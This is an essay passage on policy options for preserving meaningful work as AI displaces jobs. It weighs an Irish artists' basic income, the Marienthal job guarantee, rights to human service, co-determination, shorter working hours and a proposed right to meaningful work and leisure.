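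Counting workers' wellbeing makes sense if the aim is to preserve what work gives them. But the figure does not show whether artists felt better because they had more time for art or because they had a secure €325 a week. The trial included only arts workers, and cleaners might have gained as much from the same payment. The extra hours of art are better evidence. If the 11-hour difference lasted for three years, each extra hour cost the state about €21.

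The effect on artists' earnings is less clear. The government reports that recipients earned over €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other work. But its yearly totals work out to a gain of about €300 a month and a loss of about €270, so total earnings may hardly have changed.

The scheme's main weakness is how few people it reaches. Ireland has made it "permanent", but each group of 2,000 will receive the money for only three years before another group replaces it. Baker reports that more than 10,000 people applied and officials had selected only 1,247 by early December 2026. Some artists will wait until 2027 while officials deal with appeals, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026).

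The government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*). Paying all 10,000 applicants would cost about €172 million a year. Voters may not back that much spending. In Finland, support for a basic income dropped significantly when people learned how much taxes would have to rise, according to a commentary from King's College London.

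### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

The Austrian employment service ran a job guarantee in Marienthal from October 2020 to March 2024, nearly 90 years after Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied unemployment there. It offered work to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the programme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

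Participants trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, which paid at least the minimum wage for their occupation (around €1,500 a month). There they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Staff tried to match the jobs to people's interests. One woman who had worked in a canteen came to paint urns for a funeral parlour.

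Kasy and Lehner matched the 62 people eligible at the start into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to begin four months earlier. They surveyed both groups when only the early group had started work. The table shows the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the benefits of employment that Jahoda identified.

| Benefit | Already working | Still waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
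| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Only 43 people answered these questions. The differences in financial strain and recognition were statistically significant, the difference in activity was borderline, and the other three could be due to chance. Participants' average income also rose from €888 to €1,280 a month, so, unlike the experiment with Rohingya refugees, the trial could not separate the effect of work from that of money. A year later, Kasy and Lehner compared participants with similar people in nearby towns and still found the overall gain.

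The programme was cheap because participants were already receiving benefits. Public spending was €1,092 a month per person, compared with €850 in the nearby towns. Until the end of 2022, the extra cost was €388 a month and participants' extra income was €390, so the non-monetary gains cost the public almost nothing beyond that income.

Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced others. They would probably have noticed if every new job had replaced an existing one, but they could easily have missed a smaller effect because they had data on only one small municipality. The programme also depended on continued subsidies. Participants worked 555 more days over three and a half years than people in the nearby towns, and about 518 of those extra days were in subsidised jobs.

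A job guarantee's main weakness is that it does not preserve anyone's occupation. A translator who lost her work to AI might be offered a minimum-wage gardening job, which would give her a routine and colleagues but would not let her keep translating.

### Whether subsidised work feels needed

Subsidies and guaranteed jobs may undercut the meaning they are supposed to preserve. The social theorist Jon Elster argued in 1988 that a state cannot give people self-respect by creating jobs for that purpose. He thought people get self-respect from making something others value, and that a job that exists only for the worker's benefit does not offer that. Cordasco and Véliz made a similar objection to protecting jobs from AI.

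The problem is worst for jobs that depend most on the subsidy. If a studio needs a subsidy to keep its illustrator, its customers won't pay enough for human drawings, so she has some reason to doubt that anyone needs hers.

The evidence is limited. In Marienthal, recognition from others rose more than the sense of collective purpose, as Elster's argument would predict, but the trial was too small to show that the two gains really differed. It also compared the guaranteed jobs with unemployment, not with ordinary jobs. In Bangladesh, the refugees benefited from work that researchers had created for an experiment, though the refugees were told that the results would help charities.

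Governments can reduce the problem by buying things people use. A resident who builds a bike trail can see neighbours riding on it, whatever the reason for hiring him. This works less well when AI could provide the same thing for much less, because the worker may conclude that the town is buying it from him for his sake.

### A right to ask for a person

Giving clients the right to deal with a human leaves the choice to them. European data protection law already lets people ask for human intervention in some important decisions that companies make entirely by machine, such as refusing a loan. In California, clinics that use generative AI to send patients clinical information must generally tell them how to contact a person.

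A right to human service would go further. Suppose a clinic sells 10,000 therapy sessions a year, and a session costs it $100 with a therapist and $20 with AI. If clients ask for a therapist in 2,000 sessions, the clinic pays $160,000 more than if it used AI for all of them. If it spreads that cost evenly, the price of every session rises by $16, and clients who are content with AI subsidize those who want a therapist. If it charges the extra $80 only for sessions with a therapist, only clients who can afford it can choose one.

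Every clinic would have the same duty, so none could undercut the others by refusing to meet it. But a clinic could employ one therapist and let the waiting list grow until clients gave up, so the law would need to set a maximum wait.

This measure is strongest at making the work feel needed, because a therapist whose clients have asked for a person knows that they want one. It also burdens clients much less than a ban would, since those who prefer AI can use it. Its main weakness is that it protects only jobs in which clients ask for a human. It would do little for the illustrator, whose client is a publisher that may be happy with AI.

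### Workers' say over tasks

The illustrator's studio saved $3,000 by giving her drawing work to AI, although she would have taken a $5,000 pay cut to keep it. If employers had to negotiate such changes with their staff, the two sides could agree that she keeps the work for a pay cut between those amounts, which would leave both better off.

German employees can elect works councils, which share some decisions with the employer (co-determination). An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor staff, and since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, to assess AI. But councils mostly can't veto an employer's decision about which tasks to give to AI, and have only a right to be informed and consulted.

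Co-determination seems to change less than either side expects. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews the research and finds zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One explanation it offers is that the laws give workers little authority. Stronger powers might do more, but they would also cost more if rivals were free to automate.

Giving employees a say over tasks would cost clients little when AI saves $3,000, but it would not protect the illustrator's job when AI saves $50,000. The council could probably win her no more than severance pay. Another weakness is that only current employees have a vote, so they might agree to keep the interesting tasks for themselves and let the firm stop hiring beginners.

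### Shorter hours and the post-work reply

The economist David Spencer disagrees with the assumption behind all the measures so far, that people should keep working about as much as they do now. His *AI, automation and the lightening of work* (2024) criticises *Power and Progress* (2023), in which Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue for using AI to help workers and create new tasks for them.

Acemoglu and Johnson think much automation is only "so-so", meaning it replaces workers without making production much more efficient. A self-service checkout, for example, mostly shifts work from the cashier to the customer. They reject universal basic income as "defeatist", partly because money cannot replace the recognition and self-esteem people get from work. Jacobs's survey gives them some support, since a fifth of workers refused to leave their jobs even for 120% of their pay.

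Spencer accepts that work can be meaningful, but he objects that Acemoglu and Johnson defend full-time work without considering whether people would rather work less. Even so-so automation could benefit workers if it gave them more free time. He draws on John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by 2030.

Spencer thinks Keynes made the opposite mistake by treating all work as a burden. In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, he makes the same criticism of "post-work" writers who want to automate everything. He would use AI to make work both shorter and better, an aim he traces to Karl Marx and William Morris.

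Some evidence suggests that people can get many of the benefits of a job from a short week. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research, suggests guaranteeing people work even if their hours fall dramatically, and finds that volunteering can provide some of the same benefits. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) found that British people who moved into paid work had better mental health with as little as eight hours a week, and that longer hours brought no clear further gain. These studies concern wellbeing in general, and someone who wants to become an excellent surgeon or violinist may need far more hours.

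Shorter hours could also keep more people in an occupation by spreading scarce work among them. If AI halved the demand for 1,000 therapists who each work 40 hours a week, clinics could dismiss 500 of them or keep all 1,000 for 20 hours. Clients would get the same amount of human therapy either way. But with shorter hours, each therapist's pay would halve unless somebody made up the difference, and society would have to train twice as many therapists.

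Firms can sometimes shorten the week without cutting pay. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 2,900 employees at 141 organisations that tried a four-day week, and found less burnout and more job satisfaction than at 12 organisations that kept their usual hours. The organisations had volunteered, so they probably expected it to work.

The main weakness is that workers may lack the bargaining power to win shorter hours. According to Spencer, Keynes relied on full employment to make workers scarce enough to demand them. If AI makes workers easier to replace, employers have less reason to agree, and may use the time AI saves to cut staff instead. Preserving the demand for labour, as Acemoglu and Johnson propose, might therefore be a way to get the free time Spencer wants. Spencer himself wants workers to own and control firms, but he concedes that such radical change is unlikely.

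### A right to meaningful work and leisure

A British proposal combines many of these ideas. Siapka (2026), in *AI as threat or friend to workers?*, a blog post from the think tank Autonomy, starts from the capability approach, which judges policies by what people are able to do and be, not by their income alone. Siapka suggests using the gains from AI to pay for measures such as a four-day week or a basic income, and says people's opportunities could develop into a "right" to meaningful work and leisure.

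Including leisure in the right answers part of Arneson's old objection, because the right would also serve someone who takes a dull job to pay for a boat. But Siapka says the proposal offers no clear-cut answers, and it does not specify who would have to provide the work. If a translator lost her job to AI and sued, the judge would have to decide whether to order her employer to rehire her, order the state to find her something equally meaningful, or award her money.

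In *Against the Right to Work, For the Right to Contribute*, Desmond (2025) argues that a society is justified in recognising a right only if the right passes tests of efficacy and efficiency. Desmond also argues that the non-monetary benefits of work are not a reason to prefer a right to work over a basic income. A right to meaningful work would be even harder to deliver than a right to work, because a state that creates a job cannot ensure that the worker finds it meaningful.

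More practically, Siapka suggests that officials assess AI policies by whether they turn higher productivity into wider opportunities, provide meaningful work and leisure, and replace dehumanising tasks. For example, a health department choosing software for its hospitals might approve a system that takes over nurses' record-keeping and reject one that makes them work faster.
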